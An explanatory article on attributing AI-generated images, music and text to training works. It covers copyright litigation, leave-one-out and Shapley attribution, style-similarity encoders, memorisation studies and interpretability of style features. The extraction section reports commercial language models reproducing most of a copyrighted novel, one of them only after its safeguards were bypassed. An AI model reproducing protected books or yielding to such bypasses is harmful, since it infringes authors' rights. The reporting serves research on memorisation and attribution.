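# Tracing AI-Generated Outputs to Their Sources and Styles from Inside the Model

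## What does it mean to say that a work shaped an AI output?

Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each part of a generative model's training data contributed to a picture, song or text the model produced. Artists and publishers want these estimates for credit and payment, lawyers want them as evidence, and engineers use them to trace faults back to bad data. The usefulness of an estimate depends on what "contributed" means, and people ordinarily use the word for several different claims.

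In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released the previous August. They alleged that over five billion images had been scraped to train it. To show that her drawings were among them, Andersen relied on a search for her name on a website that indexes the images. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California found the search sufficient for her copyright claim over the training to proceed, and dismissed nearly everything else. The artists had conceded in their complaint that, in general, no output is likely to closely match any specific training image. A name search can suggest that a model was trained on an artist's drawings, but it gives no evidence about whether those drawings shaped a particular output.

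TIME reported that the artist Kelly McKernan noticed images on Twitter that seemed to be their own artwork but were not, and then learned that people were typing the name "Kelly McKernan" into image generators. One Discord server held evidence of more than 11,000 images in McKernan's style. The lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, has since grown to ten artists. In a 2024 ruling in the Northern District of California, Judge Orrick postponed deciding whether Stable Diffusion can reproduce its training images, and whether it does so by glitch or by design. The hearing on class certification and summary judgment is scheduled for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and there is no trial date.

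### How the models work

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using one small batch of examples at a time.

For a diffusion model, the training program takes a picture x₀, picks a noise level t and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε

As t grows, ᾱ_t shrinks and σ_t rises, until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a caption, and predicts the noise. The error is the squared distance between the predicted and true noise. The program computes the gradient, which is how the error would change if each parameter moved a little, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted noise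 in each of many small steps, while the user's prompt steers the predictions. A number called the seed fixes the random noise, so the same seed, prompt and parameters give the same picture. Attribution tests use this repeatability.

An autoregressive model instead produces a sequence of tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words. Tokens can also represent sound. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a music generator that uses a codec to turn each recording into a string of discrete tokens. During training, an autoregressive model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. To generate output, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

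In both kinds of model, every training example affects the same shared parameters, and ordinary training doesn't record each example's effect, so nobody can simply look up the sources of an output.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while producing a particular output, so they differ from one output to the next while the parameters stay fixed. Some patterns in the activations correspond to something a person would recognise, such as thick brushwork or a distorted guitar, and these patterns are called features. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole work, designed so that similar works have similar embeddings. The best-known source of image embeddings is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

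### Four claims that people confuse

Resemblance is a comparison between two finished objects. Viewers or listeners can judge it, or it can be measured as the distance between two embeddings, without access to the model. But it proves little about the model. Rhythm, harmony and playing style recur across many recordings, so a likeness cannot confirm that the generator used a particular track, as Kim and colleagues point out. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) found that off-the-shelf embeddings did well above chance at identifying images known to have influenced an output, but still warned that visual similarity is not the same as influence.

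To say that a model represents a style is to make a claim about its internal workings. One kind of evidence is that the style appears reliably, across many subjects, when the prompt calls for it. Stronger evidence would be a feature inside the model that is active when the style appears and whose suppression removes the style. Prompts alone can mislead, as the case of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski shows. Users of early Stable Diffusion versions added his name to prompts to get high-quality fantasy art, although Andy Baio (2022), in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, found only 15 captions that mentioned him in that sample. In version 2.0, adding his name no longer worked. Willison (2022) attributed this to a new text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, also attributed the change to how the system encodes data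 and not to any filtering out of artists, Fortune (2022) reported. If he was right, Rutkowski's pictures were as much a part of the training data as before, but his name no longer produced his style. The old encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, had been trained separately, so part of what the earlier versions associated with "Rutkowski" may have come from pictures that Stability AI never used.

A work can also shape an output in a counterfactual sense, meaning that the output would have been different without the work in the training data. Establishing this requires a second model trained without the work, or an estimate of what such a model would do. A likeness or a style feature is not enough. Most attribution research uses this sense, and the music trade has adopted it too. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* distinguishes attribution from systems that only flag similarity, because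 attribution is meant to identify a causal link.

Reproduction, where the output contains the work or a recognisable part of it, is the narrowest claim and the easiest to show to a layman. To prove it, one must compare the two closely and have some reason to think that the work was in the training data and that the matching material is not commonplace. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because each detection method catches only certain kinds of copying. Kim and colleagues' system keeps an input record, a log of the recordings supplied for each generation, but they still check for reproduction separately because the model could reproduce a training track that nobody supplied.

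All of these claims are separate from the question of which model made an image. Forensic tools can match a picture to Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, but they don't identify whose work shaped it. Wang and colleagues also treat membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an image was in its training set, as a separate problem. Andersen's name search checked membership more directly, which was possible only because the list of training images was public.

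### Units and the leave-one-out test

A counterfactual claim must specify the unit that is imagined to be removed. This may be a single work, everything by one artist, or a whole dataset such as a stock-photo library. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) uses data sources, typically authors, and treats the single work as the special case in which each work is its own source. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses groups such as artistic styles, since people often want an answer at that level. It assumes that each image belongs to exactly one group, but a painting can belong at once to groups defined by its painter, its genre and the website that hosted it.

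The leave-one-out test removes one unit, trains the model again and looks for a change. The formula in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) is

Δᵢ = V(output; model trained without i) − V(output; model trained on everything)

where V is any number that describes the model's behaviour. The choice of V matters. One option is to generate again from the same seed and measure how far the new picture has moved from the old. Retrained diffusion models tend to give similar pictures for the same seed, as *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) notes, so a large shift means something. Murata and colleagues hold the output fixed instead. They estimate how probable it is under each model, using a standard lower bound on the log-probability, and subtract the value without the group from the value with it. A positive score means that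 the group helped the model to account for the output. The two measures need not agree: a picture may change a good deal on regeneration while the original remains nearly as probable as before.

Dai and Gifford ran this test on a very small scale, using 384-image subsets of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained one model on all the images in a subset and one with each image left out, for 385 models per subset. To keep everything else as similar as possible, they used the same starting parameters and order of examples, and replaced the missing image with a black square. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they then listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Resemblance is thus a clue to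 influence, but for most pictures, none of the eight closest lookalikes was among the eight most influential images.

With five billion training images, the same procedure would take five billion more training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, usually from gradients. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict gradient-based rankings from activations alone, in milliseconds. Another way to reduce the number of training runs is to remove many works at once. In each trial, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) deleted the 1,000 training images that a method had scored highest, then retrained the model and regenerated the output from the same seed. Deleting more works is also more likely to change the output, because single works tend to matter less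 as training sets grow.

However, the effect of a group of works is not simply the sum of their individual effects. Murata and colleagues explain that works interact through the representations they share.

### Two near-duplicates and a third image

Suppose that an output requires image B and at least one of two near-duplicates, A and A′. This is plausible, since the largest single source in Baio's sample was Pinterest, where users repost images from elsewhere.

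If we remove A and retrain the model, the output stays the same because A′ is still in the training set. The same is true if we remove only A′ and keep A. Each therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the model would no longer produce the output if we removed both. The model might even have reproduced A almost line for line, and A would still score zero. When Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the case in which one training image has nearly all the influence, they are in effect assuming that the training set contains no second version of that image.

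The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a joint venture, treats substitutes differently. To calculate it, we add the images one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order credit the image that first makes the output possible. B gets the credit in four of the six orders, those where it comes second or third, because at least one near-duplicate is already there. In the two orders where B comes first, the credit goes to whichever near-duplicate comes next, A once and A′ once. B therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, of the credit, and A and A′ get 1/6 each.

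Shapley shares always add up to the total, while leave-one-out scores may not. But an exact Shapley calculation needs a model for every subset of the data, which means far more hypothetical training than leave-one-out requires. The Shapley method also gives weight to training sets that no developer would have used.

The result also depends on the unit. If the unit is the artist, and one artist made both A and A′, there are only two parties, and each gets half because both are indispensable.

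| Method | B | A | A′ | A and A′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, by image | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, by artist | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |

All of these figures are correct. Zero is the right answer for an artist who asks whether the output would have been different without A. Someone with a fixed sum to divide has good reason to prefer the Shapley value, but must still decide what counts as one party. Counting the maker of A and A′ as one party, rather than counting each work separately, raises the maker's total share from 1/3 to 1/2. If A′ is instead a stranger's repost, its appearance cuts A's share from 1/2 to 1/6, although A and the output are unchanged, and part of what A loses goes to B. The mathematics doesn't provide a rule for handling that case, so any royalty scheme that pays by such scores has to add one.

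## What does an output's resemblance to a training work prove?

Comparing an output with the training works takes far less computation than retraining the model. Kim and colleagues list this comparison as one of three approaches to attribution in music, alongside influence estimates and input records.

### How embedding search works

An encoder is a network that turns a work into an embedding. To search a training set, a program first runs the encoder over every training work and stores the results. When someone submits an output, the program encodes that too and measures how close it lies to each stored embedding, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

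s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then sorts the training works by score and returns the top few.

A search for the training work most similar to an output will always return one, even if the output doesn't derive from any single work. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) suggests that outputs may often have no single source when models are trained on large datasets. Someone therefore has to choose a similarity threshold below which the nearest work doesn't count as a match.

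The choice of encoder matters more, because it determines what counts as similar. The usual method makes two altered versions of a photograph, by blurring it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give both the same embedding. This helps the encoder recognise a dog in a blurred or bluish photograph, but it also teaches it to discard colour and texture, which are much of what people mean by an artist's style.

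In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show that the works a search returns depend on the encoder it uses. They generated pictures of particular subjects in the styles of particular artists and looked up the nearest works. For a generated dog, CLIP tended to return other dogs, regardless of the artist. Their own encoder, trained to capture style, returned works by the right artist with quite different subjects. Both results are correct nearest neighbours for the encoder used, but an artist who relied on CLIP would conclude that the generator hadn't imitated them.

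Music has the same problem. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) measures how alike a search's top-ranked tracks are on separate musical aspects, compared with randomly chosen groups of tracks, and finds that different encoders pick up different aspects. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) compares two encoders on the five million clips used to train VampNet, a music generator. CLMR is trained on audio alone, while CLAP is trained to match audio with descriptions. In the paper's listening study, the similarity rankings largely agreed with listeners' judgments, which is good evidence that the search finds music that sounds similar.

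### Searching for a style

Somepalli and colleagues call their encoder Contrastive Style Descriptors, or CSD. They define style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushwork and composition. To get examples, they searched the captions of 12 million pictures from LAION, the public collection used to train Stable Diffusion, for the names of artists, media and movements. They dropped tags too common to be informative, such as "photograph", and merged near-duplicate pictures. The resulting dataset, LAION-Styles, has 511,921 images with 3,840 tags.

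Training began from CLIP. For two pictures i and j in a batch, let ŝᵢⱼ be 1 if they share a tag and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between their embeddings. The loss for the pair is

L = −ŝᵢⱼ · log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

where k runs over other pictures in the batch and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when pictures that share a tag move closer together than pictures that don't. A second term, with a fifth of the weight, asks the encoder to give the same embedding to two versions of one picture. Here the versions differ only by flipping, rotating and resizing. Blurring and colour changes are left out because they would alter the style.

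The main test held out 16,006 of the roughly 80,000 works in WikiArt, which covers 1,119 artists, and searched the rest for the nearest neighbour of each. With CSD, the nearest work was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 0.09% for guessing. When the artist was different, the movement was usually the same. CSD repeatedly matched Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Braque. In a small survey, 30 untrained people did worse than nearly all the encoders at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one.

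The scores fell sharply when the queries were images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. This table gives the share of queries whose nearest match carried the right tag.

| Query | CSD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real painting from WikiArt | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| Generated: a painting in an artist's style | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Generated: a woman in an artist's style | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Generated: a house in an artist's style | 6.4% | 4.5% |
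| Generated: a dog in an artist's style | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Generated: prompts written by users | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The first row comes from a search of WikiArt and the others from searches of LAION-Styles, so they aren't strictly comparable. A miss may also be the generator's failure, because the tag counted as correct is the one in the prompt, even if the generator didn't produce that style. Still, for prompts written by users, the nearest match was correct about once in 17 times, and CSD did no better than CLIP on those prompts.

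Averaging over many images gives a steadier measure. For each of 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the artist's paintings into a prototype, generated several images in the artist's name, and computed their mean similarity to the prototype. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high. After looking through the images, the researchers hypothesized that a score above 0.8 for a single image strongly indicates the artist's style and a score below 0.5 indicates its absence. They didn't measure how often these cut-offs give the wrong answer.

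Greg Rutkowski scored low on version 2.1, though version 1.4 had captured his style well. Somepalli and colleagues then found a press report that his work had been excluded from the newer model's training data, and considered their result consistent with it. They also suggested that Ruan Jia and four other low scorers had been removed, either from the training data or from the model afterwards. But a low score fits equally well with the explanation from Stability AI's founder, who said that the way the system encodes data had changed.

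*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier, simpler test of the older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers chose 70 living digital artists, each with more than 100 images in LAION, and prompted the model for "Artwork from" each one. CLIP then chose among the 70 artists and three generic labels such as "Digital Artwork". Over ten rounds, it picked the right artist 81.0% of the time. When the researchers used 70 randomly generated names instead, CLIP picked the right one for six (8.6%), compared with 1.4% expected from guessing. For a larger set of 250 artists, chosen only for having the most images, CLIP was right 81.2% of the time.

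The random names rule out the possibility that any name produces a recognisable look, but they don't show where the look came from. CLIP both evaluated the outputs and encoded the generator's text prompts, so the evaluation and the generator could share associations with an artist's name that came from CLIP's own training.

A second experiment compared pictures directly, without using the names. For each artist, Casper and colleagues took one real work, the top result of an image search, and tested whether it was closer to ten imitations of that artist than to 690 imitations of the others. It was significantly closer for 63 of the 70 artists. However, when they assigned the real works to artists at random, 16 of the 70 passed, although their correction for multiple tests should have let through almost none. This is probably because ten imitations of one artist resemble each other, so an unrelated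 picture that happens to be near one of them is near them all. The gap between 63 and 16 is large enough to show real imitation overall, but a significant result for any single artist is weak evidence that the artist was imitated.

### Showing users the nearest matches

Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026), in *AI-tribution*, built embedding search into a music generator, so that users see the training songs most similar to what they have just made, along with material about the artists. They tested it with 26 musicians, media makers and ordinary listeners in 30-minute sessions. They wanted participants to encounter outputs that were memorised songs, outputs that only resembled training songs, and outputs that resembled none of them. Music generators produce near-copies too rarely for all three to occur naturally in half an hour, so the researchers staged what participants saw, even though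 the system worked.

The reception was overwhelmingly positive, and the tool encouraged people to engage more deeply with the matched songs. A good similarity search may be enough for a user who wants to avoid releasing something too close to an existing song, or to find and credit similar artists. But the paper presents the matches as information about what influenced an output, and the study can't support that reading. Participants reported how useful the matches were, but because the outputs were staged, they couldn't judge whether a listed song had influenced the one they heard.

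### Exact matches in text

A text search doesn't need an encoder, because it can look for the same words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data is public. Comparing an answer with trillions of tokens one document at a time would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, and the program can look them up like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that occur verbatim in the training data, keeps the runs with the rarest words, and shows the user documents that contain them, all within seconds.

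A verbatim match proves that those words were in the training data, which an embedding search can't do. It doesn't prove that the model got them from the document shown. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, and a short run of ordinary words may match by chance. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the documents as causes of the output. A missing match means little, because a paraphrase or translation shares no run of words with its source, and changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks a long match into two short ones.

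### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a work when it stores the work closely enough to reproduce it. To find out how often this happens, researchers try to extract training works by prompting the model, then compare the outputs with the originals.

The best-known experiment on images is by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had 890 million parameters and 160 million training images. They expected the model to memorise mostly images that appeared many times in its training data, so they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Pictures that aren't memorised should differ from one random seed to the next. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged those pictures as probably memorised, without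 comparing them to the original.

The researchers then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They measured distance pixel by pixel, as the root of the mean squared difference, and counted anything within 0.15 as extracted. This gave 94 images, and they found 13 more near-copies by eye, for a total of 107. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters. The definition was strict enough to exclude an unmistakable picture of Barack Obama, generated from a prompt for a photograph of him, because it was far from every training image.

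Even at the level of pixels, closeness can mislead. In a further experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and generated about a million pictures. One picture of a blue sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was just as close to many others, because all blue skies look much the same. Another picture was slightly further from its nearest image, at 0.07, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. The second was a memory and the first was not. The researchers therefore divided each distance by a typical distance to the neighbours:

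relative distance = ℓ(output, nearest work) / (α × average ℓ to the 50 closest works)

with α set to one half. By this measure they extracted 1,280 images, about 2.5% of the collection. The same correction would make sense for a melody or a painting style, where what matters is how much closer the output is to one work than to everything else of its kind.

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in the training data. The experiment covered only heavily duplicated images, so it doesn't show the rate for others, but the researchers extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual images when they tried those. Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, reproduced both kinds of image at higher rates. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images and three of its 500 most unusual ones, which had no duplicates. Its size probably contributed, but Google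 also trained it for longer and on fewer images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images with far less computation and found that newer systems still reproduced some training images largely intact, even when their developers had removed duplicates. A direct comparison tends to miss these copies, which Webster calls template verbatims, because parts of the image vary. Detecting them requires finding the original and then masking out those parts.

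The standard test for extracting training text takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They then measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without any need to bypass their safeguards. With safeguards bypassed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

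Those were single runs with the most productive settings found for each model, and Ahmed and colleagues say that they don't support a ranking of the companies. The results also aren't typical of books. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, most of them chosen because an earlier study had found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less. All four models have since had successors, and these percentages are no guide to how much the newer models would reproduce.

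Exact-match tests can also miss memorisation that a reader would spot at once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculates the probability that a model will continue a passage either exactly or with up to five small edits. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the probability of an exact continuation was zero, but one version a single edit away from Fitzgerald's text had a probability of 0.78. The study found much more memorisation of *Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which hardly any model had memorised, probably because *Gatsby* is duplicated far more often online, in copies and quotations. Within one family of models, the risk was generally higher in larger models, and Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model tested, had memorised more of *Orlando* than the others.

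Evidence on music is thinner. Barnett and colleagues (2024) set a similarity threshold above which a generated clip counts as approximately memorised. The later paper on AI-tribution cites their study and one other from 2024 when it states that near-copies are rare. Neither paper shows that the rate is as low in the large commercial generators.

### Other explanations for a match

How much a match proves depends on how likely it would have been anyway. In terms of odds,

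odds of copying after the match = odds before × P(match if copied) / P(match if not copied)

The last probability is practically zero for three-quarters of a *Harry Potter* novel, because nobody writes the same 50,000 words by accident. The model must have had the text from somewhere, though not necessarily from an authorised copy or a complete one. If a user pasted the work into the prompt, the model may be copying from there and not from its training. Once the prompt is ruled out, near-exact reproduction of anything long and distinctive is about the strongest evidence there can be that the model copied from its training data. It doesn't settle whether a court would find infringement.

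For a shared style, the last probability can be quite high. CSD matches about a third of real paintings to the wrong artist, usually one from the same movement. Monet and Sisley both painted rivers and gardens in broken colour, so a generator trained on Sisley and Loiseau could produce a picture that the search would assign to Monet. The work of two living illustrators who grew up on the same comics may also look alike. In music, a twelve-bar blues resembles thousands of others because the form requires it.

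A lack of resemblance doesn't prove that a training work had no influence on an output, either. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) argues that music models learn from their training data through relations other than similarity, and notes that in earlier studies a few training tracks were the most influential for almost every output. Those tracks can hardly have sounded like all of those outputs.

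A model can also learn an artist's style from other people's imitations. The tags in LAION-Styles come from captions, so a stranger's picture captioned with an artist's name counts as that artist's style. A generator trained on captioned pictures learns the same association. If a company trained a new model on the 11,000 images in Kelly McKernan's style that turned up on one Discord server, the model could learn the style without any of McKernan's own paintings. Its style score against those paintings could be as high as if the company had trained on them.

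## Do a model's internal features show whose style it is using?

Researchers with access to the generator itself can also examine its activations. They use these to describe a picture's style, to find the layers through which an artist's style enters the picture, and to look for single features that represent a style. These methods require the model but not its training images, which makes them practical for openly released generators but limits what researchers can learn from them about sources.

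### Describing style with the generator's own activations

Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024) asked in *IntroStyle* whether an image generator already describes style well enough internally to make training a separate encoder, such as CSD, unnecessary. They used an unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method compresses an image into the form the model works on, adds a little noise (step 25 of 1,000), runs the network once with an empty prompt, and records the activations of one block of layers partway through.

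These activations form a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of its grid gives the strength of the response at one place in the picture. For every channel c, the program keeps only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the grid. The distance d between pictures A and B is then

d² = Σ_c (μ_c,A − μ_c,B)² + Σ_c (σ_c,A − σ_c,B)²

Averaging over the grid discards the layout, so the description can show that a picture has many short curved strokes, but not that they form a cypress on the left. The other settings matter little, since the scores barely changed with a different distance measure or a neighbouring block and held up until about noise step 400.

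The researchers compared IntroStyle with CSD on three collections of images. The first was WikiArt, with the same number of query and reference paintings as in the CSD study. The second was DomainNet, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches. They built the third, ArtSplit, to separate style from subject. For two well-known paintings by each of 50 artists, ChatGPT wrote one prompt for the style and another for the subject. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then generated all 100 subjects in all 50 styles, 12 times each, for a total of 60,000 pictures. When the query is an original painting, a good measure of style should return pictures in that painting's style, whatever they depict.

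| Test | IntroStyle | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt: nearest work is by the same artist | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| WikiArt: same artist among the nearest 100 | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| DomainNet: nearest picture is of the same type | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| ArtSplit: matches on style (higher is better) | 0.823 | 0.636 |
| ArtSplit: matches on subject (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.183 |

The lead on WikiArt is large, but one artist's paintings may share more than a style. The same museum may have photographed many of them, for example, and activations at such a low noise level could carry traces of the camera or the file. ArtSplit avoids this problem because the queries are real paintings and all the candidates come from the generator. But the correct answer to a Klimt query is whatever Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced when prompted for Klimt. IntroStyle reads the activations of that same model, so it may be especially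 good at recognising the model's version of Klimt. Kumar and colleagues left tests on other generators to future work.

IntroStyle adds noise to a finished picture and runs it through Stable Diffusion to get the model's internal features. It doesn't observe how a model made the picture, so the picture could also be a painting by a person. The collection it searches need not be the training set. A close match therefore shows that Stable Diffusion processes two pictures similarly, but not that it learned from either of them.

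### Finding the layers that carry an artist's style

Changing the model's computation while it generates a picture gives more direct evidence. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, did this with three generators, including PixArt-α. A diffusion transformer divides the picture into patches and passes them through a series of similar blocks (28 in PixArt-α). In each block, a mechanism called attention adds information from the prompt to the patches, giving every word a weight for every patch.

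For each artist, the researchers first generated pictures from prompts such as "a river flowing through a forest in the style of claude monet". In every block, they measured how much the tokens of the artist's name added to the picture. For patch i and token j, this is

contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖

where a is the weight the patch gives to the token, v is the information the token carries, W converts that information into a change to the patch, and the sum runs over the block's parallel attention units h. They averaged the result over patches, prompts and seeds, and ranked the blocks.

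The ranking is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it. They generated the pictures again, but gave the K highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt that said "a painting" where the original named the artist. The other blocks still received the artist's name. If the style disappeared, it must have entered through the blocks that no longer received the name. They used CSD to judge whether the style had disappeared, with a threshold that corresponds roughly to leaving the artist out of the prompt.

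In PixArt-α, changing four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required changes to six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's to about twelve. Very few changes were needed for Patrick Caulfield, known for flat colour and black outlines, and James Turrell, who works with light. The researchers gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks, and its answer suggested that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is a language model's answer based on lists of names, plus some example pictures.

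To check their ranking, Zarei and colleagues also tried every run of six neighbouring blocks. The best run lowered the average CSD score from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks chosen by the ranking lowered it almost as much, to 0.778, and the ranking was about 28 times faster than trying every run.

However, because the test replaces words in the prompt, it shows where the name "Van Gogh" affects the picture. The knowledge of how to paint a thick, swirling stroke may be stored in other parts of the network, which the name only activates. The test also requires a prompt that names an artist.

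Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied choices that the prompt leaves open. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label each result as male or female, and then tried to predict the label from each layer's activations. The predictions were generally best after self-attention layers, where patches of the picture exchange information with each other but not with the prompt. By adjusting two to four of these layers, they reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, where zero is the desired mix. They tested gender, age and race, but not artistic style. If style works the same way, then when a user asks for a village under a night sky and gets something like a Van Gogh, the style would have been set in layers that the prompt-replacement test doesn't examine. That would matter to artists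 whose style appears in outputs when the prompt doesn't name them.

### Splitting activations into features

Even one block deals with subject, colour and layout at the same time. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. For the activations x at one place in the picture, it learns an approximation

x ≈ b + Σ_f z_f · d_f

where b is a constant, d_f is a fixed direction for feature f, and z_f is how active that feature is. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Researchers then look at the pictures in which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "anime". To test the name, they add more of d_f to the activations while the model generates a picture, or take some away. This is called steering.

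Features in different layers seem to represent different things. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With photographs of pets, features in the narrowest layer grouped animals by rough shape and position, features in a later layer distinguished breeds, and features in a still later layer responded to textures such as grass. With a more varied collection of images, features in the layer that had distinguished breeds responded to sketches and white backgrounds instead. The researchers took this as a possible sign of style.

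Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on hidden layers of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues report that Surkov's team tested steering thoroughly and even generated pictures from features alone. Shabalin's team took a similar approach to FLUX.1, a much larger generator with 12 billion parameters. They found a feature for anime style, but strengthening it changed the picture only when the prompt was already close to anime, as with "A cartoon". It had no effect with "A person". Weakening features was even harder, since it removed only small details and needed more complex prompts. A feature can therefore be active in anime pictures without being enough to produce anime.

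Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, which describe activations at one point in the network. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one part of the network from that part's input, also with few active features. This lets researchers calculate how earlier features contribute to a later one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1, with 49,152 features each. They fixed the attention weights at their values for one prompt, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. An earlier feature's contribution is then its activation multiplied by a weight, and the contributions of all sources add up to the later feature's input, apart from a constant.

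One of their case studies is a feature for watercolour. Its graph of contributions contained five simpler parts, none of which referred to the object in the picture, as one would hope for a feature that represents a style. Three were visual, including one for clouds and steam and one for bright, multicoloured things such as flags and coloured pencils. The other two responded to text, one to phrases like "light haze" and "smoke" and the other to words like "pastel-colored" and "lavender-colored". The researchers tested all five together on a watercolour of a cat. Weakening them produced a more realistic portrait and strengthening them made the washes looser and the colours spill, but the cat remained in both cases.

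This is the most detailed account so far of what a style might consist of inside a generator, but it is a single example, and it concerns a medium, watercolour, rather than an artist's style. Mazur and colleagues found their case studies by looking through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, and they present this one as an illustration rather than a measured effect. The graphs are also incomplete. For features on the image side, named features account for 46% of the quantity the graph is meant to explain, and error terms account for 30%.

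### What switching a feature off proves

If switching off a feature removes the style but leaves the rest of the picture the same, the model was using that feature to produce the style, at least for that prompt and seed. The result is more convincing if suppressing other features doesn't have the same effect. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for reflections in water, most of the pictures that lost their reflection kept an intact surface. Suppressing two unimportant features in the same layer just as strongly changed none of the 85 pictures.

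Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, but Mazur and colleagues usually "switched off" a feature by multiplying it by a negative number between −10 and −80, which pushes the activations far in the opposite direction. If a style vanishes under this treatment, it can be influenced through the feature, but it might have survived if the feature had only been set to zero.

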